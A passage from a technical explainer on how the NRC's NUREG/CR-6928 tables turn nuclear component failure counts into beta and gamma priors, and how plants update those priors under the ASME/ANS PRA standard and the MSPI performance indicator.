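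The early (first-hour) and late rows were identical for standby chillers, each with 61 failures in 279,348 hours, and for standby compressors, each with 22 failures in 1,683,943 hours. Kiper and colleagues called these results suspect, and the number of compressor starts supports them. A machine can accumulate at most one first hour per start, so the compressors' 23,363 starts could not have produced 1.7 million first hours. Somebody may have copied the same data into both rows or divided a total in two. In either case, an analyst cannot use the rows to determine whether failure is more likely in the first hour than in later ones.

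**Spurious operation.** Sometimes a valve or breaker changes position when nobody needs it to. The NRC listed this as a separate failure mode, but the engineers found that their own searches of the NRC's online database often gave different counts from the published dataset:

| Type of valve | Published dataset | Database search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Air-operated | 132 | 67 |
| Motor-operated | 63 | 48 |
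| Power-operated relief | 24 | 35 |
| Safety | 11 | 7 |
| Solenoid-operated | 9 | 0 |
| Manual | 6 | 0 |
| Check | 2 | 0 |

The differences go in both directions, so lost records cannot explain them all, but later recoding or different search rules might. For air-operated valves, the choice of count changes the failure rate by a factor of two.

Kiper and colleagues wanted to abolish the category and sort its events by consequence. An event that upsets the plant would count as an initiating event. One that only sets off an alarm would count towards unavailability, because staff would investigate and correct it. A valve that moves unnoticed would count as a failure on demand, because the next test or real demand would reveal it. This would match how an accident model uses the events, but someone would have to reread each record to find out what had happened.

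They made a related criticism of the common-cause figures. The check-valve data contained no spurious operations, either shared or independent, but the NRC still published a value of about 0.04 for the fraction of such failures that would affect both valves in a pair. That value has to come from the statistical prior, and an analyst who sees only the published number could easily mistake it for an observation.

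### The regulator's reply

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) answered the Pressurized Water Reactor Owners Group (PWROG) in *Staff Responses to PWROG Peer-Review Comments On NRC Spar Parameter Data* (2021). In its 2020 update of the data, published three months later, the NRC wrote that staff agreed with the comments "in a number of instances" and that the resulting changes took effect with that edition. The update also corrected errors that industry and NRC analysts had found in the 2015 figures.

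The NRC does not seem to have accepted every proposal. The update's charts still divide motor-driven pumps only into standby and running, and its list of abbreviations still includes spurious operation and separate failure modes for the first hour and later hours. The list is only weak evidence that the first-hour and later-hour modes remain, because it could contain leftovers from earlier editions. But the update also uses spurious operation as an example when it explains its new exposure times, which suggests that this category survived. The update says that a few issues remain and that work on them with the industry will depend on their importance and the resources available.

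## How NUREG/CR-6928 turns counts into probability distributions

The NRC keeps its own PRA models, called Standardized Plant Analysis Risk (SPAR) models, for every operating American reactor. Its staff use them to judge how serious an equipment failure was or to check a risk analysis submitted by a plant owner. In the early 2000s, many of the models' inputs still described equipment as it was around 1990, and some dated from the 1970s. The NRC therefore had Idaho National Laboratory estimate new inputs from recent counts, and published them in 2007 as NUREG/CR-6928.

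The inputs are of four kinds:

| Parameter | Main data in 2007 | Distribution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Component unreliability | INPO's database, 1998–2002 | Beta per demand, gamma per hour |
| Unavailability for test or maintenance | Records for the Mitigating Systems Performance Index, 2002–2004 | Beta |
| Special events, such as a pump having to restart | Unplanned demands | Mostly beta |
| Initiating events | Licensee event reports, ending in 2002 | Gamma per reactor critical year |

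Most of NUREG/CR-6928 consists of component estimates, which cover 171 combinations of component and failure mode. The data for initiating events start between 1988 and 1998, depending on how common the event is and whether its frequency was changing. The frequency of loss of offsite power came from a separate study, and most pipe-break frequencies came from experts.

### Two numbers for each row

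NUREG/CR-6928 uses beta and gamma distributions, partly because an analyst can update either one by simple addition. Many earlier PRAs had used lognormals, as WASH-1400 did, and one 1985 guide recommended a distribution in which every value of the logarithm within a range is equally likely. Idaho's analysts tried fitting different types to the component data, but so many components had no failures that they could not tell which type was best.

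Each row then needs only the two parameters $a$ and $b$. The first, called the shape, determines how wide the distribution is relative to its mean. For a gamma distribution, the standard deviation is the mean divided by $\sqrt{a}$, and the same is very nearly true of a beta distribution when the probability is small. These figures from the NRC are for beta distributions that all have a mean of 0.005, and the last column is $a + b$, the number of demands that the distribution is worth as a prior:

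| Shape $a$ | 5th percentile | 95th percentile | Weight in demands |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.0027 | 0.0078 | 2,000 |
| 1 | 0.00026 | 0.015 | 200 |
| 0.5 | 0.00002 | 0.019 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 0.0000005 | 0.023 | 60 |
| 0.1 | 0.000000000000003 | 0.029 | 20 |

Lowering the shape parameter from 10 to 0.1 raises the 95th percentile by less than a factor of four, but the 5th percentile falls almost to zero. Most of the estimation method is about choosing the shape, because the mean is easier to estimate.

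### Fitting the variation between plants

The main method is empirical Bayes, which estimates the prior from the differences between plants. It assumes that each plant has its own failure probability, and that these probabilities follow a beta distribution whose $a$ and $b$ are unknown. The calculation has four steps:

1. Add up the failures and demands of all components of one type at each plant.
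2. Pick trial values of $a$ and $b$, and calculate how probable each plant's count would be under them.
3. Multiply the results for all the plants.
4. Search for the values of $a$ and $b$ that make this product as large as possible.

For a plant with $n_i$ failures in $D_i$ demands, the probability in step 2 is

$P(n_i) = \binom{D_i}{n_i}\,\frac{B(a+n_i,\; b+D_i-n_i)}{B(a,b)}$

where $B$ is the beta function, the constant that makes a beta distribution's total probability equal one. Statisticians call this the beta-binomial model. For failures over time, the gamma-Poisson model does the same job. With $n_i$ failures in $T_i$ hours, the probability is

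$P(n_i) = \frac{\Gamma(a+n_i)}{\Gamma(a)\,n_i!}\left(\frac{b}{b+T_i}\right)^{a}\left(\frac{T_i}{b+T_i}\right)^{n_i}$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that are not whole.

An invented example shows what the search finds. Ten plants have each run a pump for 1,000 hours, and there have been ten failures altogether. The simple rate is 0.001 per hour however the failures are spread, but the fit depends on the spread:

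| Record | Failures at the ten plants | Fitted distribution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uneven | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 4 | Gamma(1.25, 1,250 hours) |
| Even | 1 at every plant | None |
| Concentrated | 10 at one plant, 0 at the other nine | Gamma(0.03, 31 hours) |

If all ten plants had the same true rate, their counts would have a variance of about 1 from chance alone. The counts in the uneven record have a variance of about 1.8, and in the fitted distribution the excess represents real differences between the plants. In that distribution, 90% of plants have rates between 0.00008 and 0.0028 failures per hour.

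The even record shows less variation than chance alone would produce, so the product in step 3 keeps growing as $a$ and $b$ increase together, and the search never reaches a maximum. For the concentrated record, the fit succeeds but gives an absurd distribution, with a 5th percentile that has more than forty zeros after the decimal point.

The analysts tried grouping the data by individual component instead of by plant, but so few components had failures that the fit often gave no result, or gave a shape parameter so small that the 5th percentile was not credible. Grouping by plant worked better, but it hides differences within a plant. For example, it would combine the two groups of valves at Oconee, although one failed about 27 times as often per demand as the other.

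The fitted mean is an average over plants, so, like the means in the Swedish book, it can differ a good deal from total failures divided by total demands. In the NRC's 2020 update, for example, compressors that normally run failed to start 52 times in 7,855 demands, or 0.0066 per demand. The published mean is 0.0136, about twice as high.

### When the fit fails

The fallback for a failed fit starts by ignoring the differences between plants. It pools all the failures and all the exposure, then updates a standard prior, the Jeffreys prior, which is worth half a failure. For a probability per demand, the prior is Beta(0.5, 0.5), and $n$ failures in $D$ demands turn it into Beta(n + 0.5, D − n + 0.5). For a rate, $n$ failures in time $T$ give Gamma(n + 0.5, T). The means are

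(n + 0.5)/(D + 1) for a probability per demand, and

(n + 0.5)/T for a rate.

The extra half failure keeps the estimate above zero. The check valves in the 2020 update never failed to open in 44,791 demands, so their estimate is 0.5/44,792, or about 0.000011 per demand.

When there were only a few failures and the fit gave no result, NUREG/CR-6928 (2007) kept the mean of the Jeffreys distribution but set the shape parameter to 0.5, which made the distribution much wider. The idea comes from the constrained noninformative distribution, which has a chosen mean and otherwise assumes as little as possible. For probabilities, the exact version has a shape parameter between about 0.32 and 0.5, depending on the mean, which the report simplified to 0.5 throughout.

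They also set a floor. If the fit gave a shape below 0.3, they raised it to 0.3 and recalculated $b$ to keep the same mean, because they considered the 5th percentiles of wider distributions unrealistic. The later updates changed both rules:

| Result of the fit | 2007 report | 2020 update |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Usable | Fitted distribution | Fitted distribution |
| Shape below about 0.3 | Fitted mean, shape raised to 0.3 | Pooled Jeffreys distribution |
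| No detectable variation, usually with more than five failures | Pooled Jeffreys distribution | Pooled Jeffreys distribution |
| No result for other reasons | Jeffreys mean, shape 0.5 | Pooled Jeffreys distribution |

The updates treat a fitted distribution as too wide if its 5th percentile is more than four orders of magnitude below its mean, which roughly corresponds to a shape parameter below 0.3.

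The wide fallback and the Jeffreys distribution are identical when there are no failures, since both then have a shape of 0.5. With 50 failures, the Jeffreys distribution has a shape of 50.5 and is far narrower.

The new rule for very small shapes can perversely produce the same narrow distribution whether the evidence shows that plants differ enormously or that they are all alike. Under the 2007 rules, the concentrated record above becomes Gamma(0.3, 300 hours), with a 95th percentile of 0.0046 per hour. Under the newer rules, it becomes Gamma(10.5, 10,000 hours), with a 95th percentile of 0.0016 per hour. The even record gives the same distribution, even though one plant in the concentrated record has a rate of 0.01 per hour.

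A change of method can also look like a change in the equipment. In 2007, the row for small internal leaks in check valves had 23 failures in 51 million hours. The published mean was 0.0000015 per hour, with the shape raised to 0.3. The 2020 row has 58 failures in 807 million hours, a mean of 0.00000007 and a shape of 58.5. The published mean fell by a factor of twenty, but failures divided by hours fell only by a factor of six. The remaining factor of about three comes from replacing an average over plants with a pooled estimate. (The later row also covers almost nine times as many valves, so even the sixfold fall may not mean that any valve improved.)

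### The diesel generator row

The 2020 update is the third revision of the 2007 figures and generally uses data from 2006 to 2020. Idaho National Laboratory still listed it as the latest edition in January 2025. According to the NRC's *Reactor Operational Experience Results and Databases*, a web page last revised in April 2024, the agency planned the next edition for around 2026, with data through 2025.

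In the 2020 update, 234 diesel generators had 136 failures to start in 61,363 demands. The fit to the plants' records succeeded, so the NRC published the fitted distribution. The counts also let us calculate the pooled distribution that would have replaced it if the fit had failed:

| | Pooled Jeffreys | Published fit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distribution | Beta(136.5, 61,227.5) | Beta(23.8, 10,700) |
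| Mean | 0.00222 | 0.00222 |
| 5th to 95th percentile | 0.0019 to 0.0025 | 0.0015 to 0.0030 |
| Weight as a prior | About 61,000 demands | About 10,700 demands |

The means agree to three figures, but the pooled distribution has almost six times the weight. It describes uncertainty about the industry average, with a standard deviation of about 9% of the mean. The fitted distribution describes how far a single plant may be from that average, with a standard deviation of about 20%. It is wider because it includes variation between plants. A prior for one plant has to allow for that variation, so the fitted distribution is the appropriate choice.

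The 20% figure is uncertain. If the diesels are spread over about 100 plants, each plant had an average of 1.4 failures. Chance alone would give such counts a variance of about 1.4, and a real variation of 20% between plants would raise it by only about 6%. But chance would also make the variance of 100 such counts differ by about 16% from one set of records to another. By this rough calculation, a shape parameter a third of 23.8, or several times 23.8, would have fitted the records almost as well.

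The 2007 distribution, Beta(1.075, 236.2), has a mean of 0.0045, with 5th and 95th percentiles of about 0.0003 and 0.013. Between the two editions, the number of demands grew by a factor of 2.5, but the prior's weight grew by a factor of 45. An average diesel would take about six hundred years to accumulate as many demands as the 2020 prior represents, compared with eleven years for the 2007 prior.

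Plants may have become more alike in the meantime, but the longer data period may account for part of the change. The analysts preparing the 2007 report found that most of the plants with the worst records in the late 1980s and the 1990s had become ordinary performers a few years later. If bad spells are temporary, fifteen years of data will average many of them out and make the plants look more similar than five years of data would. An analyst who used the 2020 prior to judge a plant's last three years would then be too reluctant to conclude that its diesels had got worse.

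The 2007 report also included rounded values for use in the SPAR models. The analysts rounded each mean to 1, 1.2, 1.5, 2, 2.5 or a whole number from 3 to 9, times a power of ten, which changed it by no more than about 15%. Rounding to one significant figure could have changed a mean by a third, and the errors multiply when an accident requires several failures. The diesel row became Beta(1, 199), with a mean of 0.005. The 2020 update leaves rounding to the user.

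### One table with two uses

The NRC put the 2007 estimates directly into the SPAR models, and analysts could also use them as priors for plant-specific updates. The wide fallback distribution was meant for these updates, since a plant's own data can quickly outweigh it.

In a SPAR model with no plant-specific update, nothing narrows the distribution. All of its width passes into the uncertainty of the core damage frequency. It can also raise the mean result. Suppose an accident requires two diesels to fail, and both take their failure probability $p$ from the same row. When the analyst draws random values to calculate the uncertainty, both diesels should get the same value each time, so the result depends on the average of $p^2$. For a small probability, that average is approximately

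mean² × (1 + 1/a).

With a shape of 23.8, the result is 4% higher than the square of the mean. With a shape of 0.5, it is three times the square of the mean, and with a shape of 0.3, more than four times.

The NRC dropped the wide fallback because it made the core damage frequency too uncertain, and because the table is mainly used in SPAR models. That is a reasonable objection to a shape parameter of 0.5, which the analysts had chosen by convention rather than estimated from differences between plants. But the pooled distribution that replaced it relies on the strong assumption that the plants are alike. If they aren't, it gives the wrong uncertainty for the particular plant that each SPAR model describes. The fit may fail because the plants are alike, or only because there were too few failures to tell.

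Ma, lead author of the 2020 update, reports in *Operating Experience Data Analysis for U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* that plant owners still widely use the estimates as generic inputs to their own PRAs. Ma also describes ongoing work to revise the NRC's handbook of estimation methods.

The rows for air-operated valves in the 2020 update show how the rules can affect those owners. In 165,942 demands, the same 1,755 valves failed to open 50 times and failed to close 27 times. The fit for failures to close worked and gave a prior worth about 3,400 demands. For failures to open, the table lists the pooled distribution, worth about 166,000 demands. It's hard to think of a physical reason why plants would differ widely in how well their valves close but hardly at all in how well they open.

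Suppose a plant has three failures to open and three failures to close in 1,000 demands. Its estimate for failing to close rises from 0.00019 to 0.00083, more than fourfold. Its estimate for failing to open rises only from 0.00030 to 0.00032, although the plant's record is about ten times worse than the industry's. An analyst who considers so small a change unreasonable can keep the published mean and go back to a shape of 0.5, which gives a prior of roughly Beta(0.5, 1,640).

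### Rows that still depend on older data

Some rows in the 2020 update rely on older work, and the dates printed beside them do not always make this clear. Large leaks are the most common case. The NRC counts a leak from a water system as small if it is between 1 and 50 gallons a minute and as large if it exceeds 50. In 2007, NUREG/CR-6928 estimated the rate of large external leaks as 0.07 times the rate of small ones, and used a factor of 0.02 for internal leaks. It gave both large-leak distributions a shape parameter of 0.3.

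The 2020 means follow from the same two factors. For air-operated valves, the rate of small external leaks is 3.4 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, and multiplying it by 0.07 gives the published rate for large leaks, 2.4 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. The new counts of small leaks therefore affect the large-leak estimate, but the ratio and the shape of the distribution have not changed. The table labels these rows as fitted or pooled, although neither method produced their shape.

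Some rows for the reactor protection system, which shuts the reactor down automatically, did not change between 2007 and 2020. In data from the late 1980s and early 1990s, bistables, the switches that trip when a measurement passes a set limit, failed 55 times in 102,094 demands. The 2020 table labels this row as a pooled Jeffreys estimate, which would be about Beta(55.5, 102,040), but the printed parameters are Beta(0.5, 919.3), the wide fallback from 2007. An analyst who relied on the label would expect an error factor of about 1.2, but the printed distribution has one of 8.4.

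The row for air dryers repeats an estimate from the Savannah River Site's generic database, again with a shape parameter of 0.3, and is not based on failure counts. The special events have no new data either, and Idaho National Laboratory says its component and system studies have largely superseded them.

Some of the assumptions behind such rows can now be checked against newer records. In 2007, NUREG/CR-6928 had no data on diesel-driven pumps running beyond the first hour, so it multiplied the first-hour failure rate by 0.06 and got 0.000095 per hour. The corresponding row in the 2020 update, for engine-driven pumps, records 15 failures in 4,754 hours and gives a rate of about 0.0033 per hour, 34 times the earlier estimate. For these pumps, the rate after the first hour is five times the first-hour rate, so the assumption that later failures would be much rarer was also wrong.

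The analysts had also used the diesel generators' running failure rate for combustion turbine generators, because they had so little data on the turbines. The 2020 rate for the turbines is more than five times as high, although it is based on only four failures.

The NRC could test the leak factors in a similar way. The 2020 table has about 180 small external leaks from valves and pumps. If the factor of 0.07 is right, there should have been about a dozen large leaks over the same period, which would be enough for a rough check. But the table has no counts of large leaks.

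## Updating an industry average with one plant's data

American plant owners widely use the NRC's table as the starting point for their own PRAs, despite the weaknesses of some rows. Part of the reason is that an analyst can update a row's beta or gamma prior by addition, whereas a lognormal prior needs numerical integration. The table is also free, and an owner who wanted a different industry average would have to build it from confidential records. The figures also appear in general engineering textbooks. O'Reilly's *Appendix B Generic Failure Data*, from the second edition of *Reliability and Risk Analysis*, takes its data from the table's 2007 and 2020 editions.

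The NRC's own use of the figures probably matters more. When a plant owner asks to change its licence, NRC staff may check the owner's risk analysis against the agency's SPAR model of that plant. If both models start from the same generic data, any disagreement must come from the plant's records or the way the models are built, which makes it easier to trace. The NRC also expected its staff to use the figures as priors in some detailed evaluations of equipment failures.

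The remaining reason is a professional standard that asks plants to combine generic data with their own.

### What the PRA standard asks for

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) and the American Nuclear Society (ANS) jointly publish a standard for nuclear PRAs. It uses capability categories to grade each part of a PRA by how detailed, realistic and plant-specific the work is. Category I is the least sophisticated and suits only a limited number of applications, while Category III supports a wide variety.

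Four requirements, labelled DA-D1 to DA-D4, cover the estimation of failure probabilities and rates. In the 2009 edition, DA-D1 sets out when an analyst needs the plant's own data:

| Category | Events that need the plant's own data | Events for which generic data are enough |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I | Those representing unusual features of the plant, if data exist | All others |
| II | Those that contribute significantly to the calculated risk | All others |
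| III | All events | None |

At Categories II and III, the analyst normally combines the plant's data with generic data through a Bayesian update or an equivalent statistical method, but may leave out the generic data if they can show that the plant has enough data of its own. The prior should either contain almost no information or represent the variation among plants in the industry.

DA-D2 applies when neither plant-specific nor generic data exists. The analyst may use figures for the most similar equipment, adjusting them if necessary, or rely on expert judgement and record the reasons. The NRC's analysts did this for combustion turbines in 2007.

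For uncertainty, DA-D3 accepts a description in words under Category I, requires a mean and a statistical range for the significant events under Category II, and requires both for every event under Category III.

At Categories II and III, DA-D4 requires a check that the posterior from a Bayesian update is reasonable, given how much evidence the prior and the plant's record each contribute. The standard's examples include looking for odd shapes, such as two peaks, and for conflicts between the prior and the plant's record. A conjugate update of a row in the NRC's table won't produce two peaks, so conflicts are the main concern for these rows.

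The guidelines for data analysts from EPRI (2013), the American electricity industry's research institute, quote the NRC as expecting Category II to be adequate for most applications. So in practice, a plant needs to combine its data with the industry's for the events that matter most to its risk, and can use the table's values for the rest.

### Why plants follow the standard

The standard owes much of its influence to the NRC's *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Risk-Informed Activities* (2020), better known as Regulatory Guide 1.200. The guide describes one way for an owner to show that a PRA is good enough to support a regulatory decision. A team of qualified reviewers compares the PRA with the standard and records the PRA's strengths and weaknesses. If the team follows a process the NRC has endorsed, the agency's own reviewers can concentrate on the PRA's key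 assumptions and the problems the team found, instead of examining the whole PRA in depth.

The guide is not legally binding, and an owner can justify a different approach, but doing so would presumably lengthen the review.

The current version, Revision 3, endorses the 2009 edition of the standard, with exceptions and clarifications. The two societies have since revised the standard more than once, most recently in ASME's *Standard for Level 1/Large Early Release Frequency Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2024). In 2022, NRC staff drafted a fourth revision of the guide, *Draft Regulatory Guide DG-1395*, which still referred to the 2009 edition. The web page for the NRC's *Risk-Informed Activities Technical Guidance Program* still listed Revision 3 in November 2025. A plant that relies on the NRC's endorsement therefore still follows data requirements from 2009.

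### How the 2007 table compares with the standard

The NRC's 2007 report compares itself with the 2002 edition of the standard, as later amended. The analysts considered DA-D1 and DA-D2 not applicable because an industry average has no plant-specific data to combine. They rated the table at Category III for DA-D3 because every row has a mean and a distribution.

They claimed Category II/III for DA-D4 because they had used a Jeffreys prior for components with no failures. That is a sensible way to estimate a row without failures, but it has little bearing on whether the row will give a reasonable posterior when a plant uses it as a prior.

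The analysts rated the table's grouping of components between Categories II and III. They had separated valves by what drives them and by whether they control flow or remain on standby, but a Category III analysis might also separate them by size. The standard also calls for analysts to look for outliers, components whose records do not fit the rest of the group. The NRC's analysts doubted that an industry average should always exclude outliers, because they help show how much the industry varies. A prior estimated without the worst plants would be too narrow for use at those plants.

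According to the report, using the table does not by itself give a plant these ratings, because the category of a plant's PRA also depends on how its analysts collected and interpreted the plant's data and how they did the update. A plant that used every row without adding its own data would fall short of Category II on DA-D1, even though the table is rated Category III on DA-D3.

Some inputs have to come from the plant itself. The 2007 table does not cover two redundant pumps being out for maintenance at the same time. For a loss of cooling water, the report gives an industry-average frequency but says a sophisticated study would instead build a fault tree of the plant's own system. The table also leaves out repairs. After reviewing records for several components, the analysts concluded that staff could have repaired or recovered at most 10 to 20% of failures within minutes, and they advised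 users not to assume any such recovery.

The plant's records must also cover the same kind of equipment as the table. The 2007 valve rows include only valves with 20 or fewer demands a year, because those resemble the valves in the SPAR models. A plant that updates these rows should therefore leave out a valve that opens every day.

### Two failures in 500 demands

The air-operated valve rows in the NRC's 2020 update show how much the choice of prior can matter. The prior for failing to open is pooled and the prior for failing to close is fitted, although both cover the same valves. Suppose that one plant's valves have failed to open twice and failed to close twice in 500 demands:

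| | Fails to open | Fails to close |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prior | Beta(50.5, 166,000) | Beta(0.638, 3,380) |
| Prior mean | 0.000304 | 0.000189 |
| Plant's own failures ÷ demands | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Posterior | Beta(52.5, 166,498) | Beta(2.638, 3,878) |
| Posterior mean | 0.000315 | 0.000680 |
| Posterior 5th to 95th percentile | 0.00025 to 0.00039 | 0.00016 to 0.0015 |

The estimate for failing to open rises by 4%, while the estimate for failing to close rises by a factor of 3.6. Failing to open had the higher estimate before the update, but the estimate for failing to close is now more than twice as high, although the plant's record is identical for both. An engineer who used these results to decide which problem to fix first would be basing that decision on a difference in statistical method.

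We can see where the difference comes from by writing the posterior mean as a weighted average:

posterior mean = (1 − w) × prior mean + w × plant's own rate, where w = D/(a + b + D)

Here D is the plant's number of demands, and a + b is the weight of the prior in demands. The value of w is 500/166,550, or 0.3%, for failing to open and 500/3,881, or about 13%, for failing to close. To double the estimate for failing to open, the plant would need about 51 failures in its 500 demands, or about one in ten. A single failure to close would more than double the estimate for failing to close.

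Swapping the estimation methods used for the two failure modes would roughly swap the results. If the NRC had pooled the industry's 27 failures to close, the prior would be about Beta(27.5, 165,900), and the plant's two failures would raise the mean only from 0.000166 to 0.000177. If the prior for failing to open had its published mean but a shape of 0.5, the plant's two failures would raise the estimate to about 0.0012, almost four times the value in the table above. The valves and their records are the same in every case, so the estimation method determines how much the plant's own data change the estimate.

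The table also has a row that combines both failure modes, with a fitted prior of Beta(0.832, 1,490). Updating this prior with the plant's four failures in 500 demands gives a probability of 0.0024 that a valve fails in either mode. Updating the two modes separately and adding the results gives 0.0010.

Motor-operated valves have had more than three times as many demands as air-operated valves, and the fit worked for both of their failure modes. Two failures in 500 demands would raise the estimate for failing to open from 0.00034 to 0.00058, and the estimate for failing to close from 0.00023 to 0.00062. Plants evidently differ in how often their motor-operated valves fail to open, so they probably differ for air-operated valves too, and the fit may have missed this by chance.

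A pooled prior is also hard to reconcile with DA-D1, which calls for a prior that either represents variation in the industry or contains almost no information. A pooled prior equivalent to about 166,000 demands does neither. With such a prior, an analyst could perform the Bayesian update correctly and still give the generic evidence far too much weight.

The NRC can reply that the table is mainly for its SPAR models. Pulling a plant's estimate somewhat towards the industry average is also reasonable, since a plant's bad record is often temporary. But when 500 demands of plant data get a weight of only 0.3%, the plant's estimate can hardly differ from the average.

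### Checking the prior before the update

In a note to the 2020 table, the NRC repeats its earlier advice to check a prior against the plant's data before updating it, citing DA-D4 and a section of its handbook of estimation methods. The check is necessary because the calculation produces a result even when the prior and the plant's record disagree badly.

One way to check whether the prior fits the plant is to calculate how likely the plant's record would be if the prior were right. We can do this by putting the published values of $a$ and $b$ into the beta-binomial formula from the previous section. The probability of two or more failures in 500 demands is about 1.1% for failing to open and about 0.9% for failing to close.

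Both priors therefore fit the plant's record about equally badly. An analyst who treated a probability below 5% as a warning would have to stop in both cases. If the analyst updated the priors anyway, the posterior for failing to close would move a good way towards the plant's record, but the posterior for failing to open would not reveal the conflict. Even with five failures to open in 500 demands, which has a probability of less than one in a million under the prior, the updated estimate would be only 0.00033.

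A low probability can occur by chance even when the prior is right. Among about a hundred plants, we would expect roughly one to have a record this unusual in any given row. An analyst also updates many rows for each plant, and should expect a few false alarms when checking them all. For failure to open, the probability would still be only about 2% if the prior had the same mean and a shape parameter of 0.5, so pooling does not fully explain the conflict.

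The sensible response is to recheck the maintenance records. Someone may have classified a slow valve as a failed one, or left out some of the demands. The two failures may have happened to the same valve because the first repair did not work. The valves may also be in unusually dirty or hot service, in which case the industry average describes different equipment.

If the record turns out to be right, the analyst still has to choose a prior, and the choice matters a great deal:

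| Prior for failing to open | Estimate after 2 failures in 500 demands |
| --- | --- |
| Published pooled prior | 0.00032 |
| Same mean, shape 0.5 | 0.0012 |
| Jeffreys prior, no industry data | 0.0050 |

The highest estimate is about 16 times the lowest. The Jeffreys prior uses no data from other plants, which seems wasteful for an ordinary valve. With the published prior, the plant's own data barely affect the estimate. The middle option is easier to defend, although its shape is set only by convention. EPRI's guidelines cover validating an update by visual review, statistical tests and engineering judgement, and a case like this one probably needs all three.

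### When the plant's failures are already in the average

A more basic objection is that this procedure counts some of the evidence twice. The plant reports its failures to the industry database, the NRC uses them to estimate the prior, and the plant's analyst then updates that prior with the same failures. Bayes' rule assumes that the prior does not already include the new data.

For one plant among about a hundred, the effect is usually small. An average plant contributed about 1,660 of the 165,942 air-operated valve demands in the 2020 update, or about 110 a year. Suppose the plant's two failures to open and its 500 demands all fell between 2006 and 2020, the period that the table covers. With a pooled prior we can simply subtract them:

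1. Without the plant's 500 demands, the industry had 48 failures in 165,442 demands, and the mean of the Jeffreys distribution is 0.000293.
2. Updating that with the plant's two failures gives 0.000304, which is exactly the published prior.
3. Updating the published prior with the same two failures gives 0.000315.

Counting the plant twice makes the estimate about 4% too high. That error hardly matters in a PRA, but it accounts for the entire increase from the update. If plants are alike, as pooling assumes, the published row already includes all the information these 500 demands can add, and the analyst should use it unchanged.

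A fitted prior is harder to correct, because the NRC would have to leave the plant out and repeat the fit. We can estimate the effect by assuming that a hundred plants had equal numbers of demands and that this plant had no other failures to close. Leaving the plant out would then lower the mean of the prior by about 5%. The updated estimate would change by only 1% or 2%, because most of it comes from the plant's own two failures.

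Double counting matters more when a row covers only a few machines. The hydro turbine generator row covers two, with six failures to start in 6,362 demands, and its pooled prior is Beta(6.5, 6,360). If both machines belong to one plant, updating the prior with that plant's full record would count every failure twice. The mean would barely change, but the standard deviation would fall by more than a quarter, so the estimate would look more certain without any new evidence.

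The combustion turbine generator row has the same weakness in principle, since it covers only three machines. But its fitted prior for failing to start carries only as much weight as about 17 demands, although the machines have had 419 in total. A plant record of a hundred or more demands would therefore outweigh the prior, however much the plant's own failures had affected it.

An analyst can avoid the overlap by using only plant data from after the period the table covers. The 2020 update covers data through the end of that year, and an average plant would have had about 600 more demands on its air-operated valves by mid-2026. But the plant's older failures then count only through the industry average, where a pooled row gives them almost no influence on the plant's own estimate. A hierarchical model avoids both problems by estimating the variation between plants and each plant's own failure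 probability together, so every failure counts once. It needs every plant's records, but the published table contains only totals.

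## Industry baselines as a yardstick for plant performance

The NRC also uses industry averages to decide which plants need closer inspection. Since 2000, it has assessed reactors partly by indicators that plant owners calculate from their own records. One of them, the Mitigating Systems Performance Index (MSPI), compares the performance of a plant's safety equipment with an industry baseline and expresses the difference as a change in core damage frequency.

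The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Regulatory Assessment Performance Indicator Guideline* (2013) gives the rules for calculating the index. The institute, which represents the industry, developed the guideline with NRC staff. Every quarter, plant owners calculate the index for five systems, including emergency power and cooling water, using the last three years of data.

### The formula

The index for a system is the sum of an unavailability term and an unreliability term:

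MSPI = UAI + URI

UAI = sum of B × (plant's unavailability − baseline unavailability)

URI = sum of B × (plant's failure probability − baseline failure probability)

The unavailability sum covers the trains in the system, the redundant sets of equipment that can each do the system's job. The unreliability sum covers each monitored component and failure mode.

The weight B, called the Birnbaum importance, is the core damage frequency if a component is certain to fail minus the frequency if it is certain to work. At the invented plant in the first section, the path in which both diesels fail would have a frequency of 0.04 × 0.02, or 0.0008 per year, if one diesel were certain to fail. It would be zero if that diesel were certain to work, so B is 0.0008 per year. Owners take B from their plant's own PRA and increase it to allow for common-cause failures. For diesels, the guideline's standard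 multipliers range from 1.25 to 3.

A system is Green if the index is no more than 10⁻⁶ per year, White above that, Yellow above 10⁻⁵ and Red above 10⁻⁴. Any colour other than Green can lead to more inspection.

The formula adds the effects of separate changes, so it underestimates the effect of several parts getting worse together. If each diesel's failure probability at the invented plant rose from 0.02 to 0.04, the frequency of that path would rise by 0.000048 per year, but the formula gives 0.000032. The NRC accepted this error because it becomes serious only for large changes, which would already have attracted attention. The guideline does not allow anyone to dispute a result with a more accurate PRA calculation.

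### One failure and then two

The plant's failure probability in the formula is a Bayesian estimate. For a diesel failing to start, the prior is Beta(0.492, 97.9), which has a mean of 0.005 and carries the weight of about 98 demands of data. It is a constrained noninformative distribution, the type on which the NRC based its wide fallback in the 2007 table. Each quarter, the owner updates this same prior with the latest three years of data, so older failures no longer count.

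Suppose a plant has two diesels, each with a B of 0.0003 per year, and they have started 100 times between them in three years. (Two average diesels in the 2020 update would have started about 105 times.) The owner pools their records and uses the same estimate for both. The index values below are in millionths per year and cover only failures to start:

| Failures in 100 starts | Plant's own rate | Bayesian estimate | Index without a prior | Index with the prior | Index with the prior and cap |
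| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.0025 | −3.0 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.0075 | +3.0 | +1.5 | −1.0 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.0126 | +9.0 | +4.5 | +2.0 |

The prior and the plant's record have almost equal weight, so the prior roughly halves the effect of each failure. A prior as heavy as the 2020 update's would make the index nearly useless, because two failures would barely change the estimate.

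Even with the prior, a single failure would turn this system White. The baseline predicts half a failure in 100 starts, but failures come in whole numbers, so a plant with ordinary diesels will always appear better or worse than the baseline over that many starts.

### The cap on a single failure

The last column of the table applies a cap, so the most significant failure in a system can add no more than 5 × 10⁻⁷ to the index unless the uncapped index is already above 10⁻⁵. With the cap, the example plant stays Green after one failure and turns White after a second.

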